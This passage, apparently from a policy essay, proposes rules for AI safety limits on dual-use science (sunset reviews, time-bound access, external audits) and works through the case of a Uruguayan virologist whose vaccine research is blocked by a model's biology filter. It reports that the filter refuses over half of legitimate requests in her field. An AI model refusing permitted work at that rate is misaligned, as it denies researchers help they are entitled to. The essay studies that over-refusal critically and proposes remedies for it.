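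A necessary limit could lapse through carelessness. For the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the limit could continue until an outside panel agrees to end it, but the developer would still have to publish its reasons for keeping the limit every six months. Access can also have an end date. Hurel and colleagues include time-bound access among the principles behind their security controls. Vetted users could renew their access once a year with a short form if nothing has changed.

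All these clauses are promises by a company about its own conduct, so Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition still has to be met. The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors, who could check a sample of refusals and appeals each year. An independent body like the one Toh and Jain propose would be more trustworthy, because the company wouldn't choose it, but it would take longer to set up. Until such a body exists, auditors who publish their findings are probably the best available check.

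### A virologist whose request is blocked

Example:

A virologist runs a laboratory at a non-profit institute with 12 staff in Uruguay. She wants to know why a cattle vaccine protects less well than it did five years ago. She asks Fable 5.2 to compare proteins from recent virus samples with the strain in the vaccine. The biology filter blocks the request and passes it to Opus 5.

Under the arrangements of late 2026, she has few ways to get more help:

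- Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme accepts individuals, but it changes only the cybersecurity filters.
- The life-sciences scheme started with organisations in the United States, and she has no date by which it will admit others.
- As the head of a non-profit laboratory, she could apply for Anthropic's plan for scientists and for up to $50,000 in credits. When Anthropic announced the plan, it limited biologists to Opus models.
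- OpenAI's special access programme is for institutions that have a service agreement, and hers doesn't.

Suppose she has 100 tasks a month and the filters block 95 of them. As in the earlier examples, an unblocked task is worth 2 and a blocked one is worth 1, so her tasks are worth 105 a month with Fable and 100 without it.

Under the nine clauses, her case might go like this:

1. **Day 1.** She sees that Opus 5 wrote the answer and that the category is "dual-use virology". The published scope lists comparisons of existing virus samples as work for vetted laboratories. The error rates show that the public filter blocks more than half of the legitimate requests in her field, so she stops trying to rephrase the question.
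2. **Day 3.** She applies with her identity document, the institute's registration and a letter from its biosafety committee. The institute has no security team, so she arranges to use the model through a national university's protected system.
3. **Day 15.** The developer approves her for comparisons of existing samples. It refuses a second request, for predictions of which future mutations would let the virus escape the vaccine. The reason it gives is that the same predictions could help someone make a more dangerous virus.
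4. **Day 18.** She appeals. She argues that vaccine makers need these predictions to prepare the next version.
5. **Day 36.** Two virologists from an outside panel uphold the refusal. They suggest that a vetted vaccine laboratory run the predictions and send her only the results that she needs to choose a new vaccine strain.

Her nationality is never given as a reason, although a government might want to use it. Under Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition, officials could cite their inability to inspect her laboratory or prosecute her if she lies, because fair-minded people could accept that as relevant. It would count for less if Uruguay's authorities inspected the laboratory and shared the results. Saying only that she is foreign would not be enough, because it would treat her the same as someone who works in a hostile state's weapons programme.

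If the approval opens 60 of the 95 blocked tasks, she gets 165 tasks a month instead of 105. The application might take her as long as 10 tasks would, and she would make up that time within a week. She would lose 60 tasks for every month of delay, so the deadlines matter a lot to her.

In the fourth month, the US government orders the developer to cut off foreign users. The developer can't give her 30 days' notice, but within two days it tells her what the order covers. She exports her results and goes back to Opus 5. She completes 65 fewer tasks a month until the government lifts the order.

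When she publishes her study of the vaccine, she states which model she used, which analyses the filters blocked and when she lost access. At the six-month review, the developer allows all registered laboratories to compare existing samples without the limit, because several open-weight models can now do this work. The developer renews the limit on predicting escape mutations and publishes its reasons, which she can challenge at the next review.
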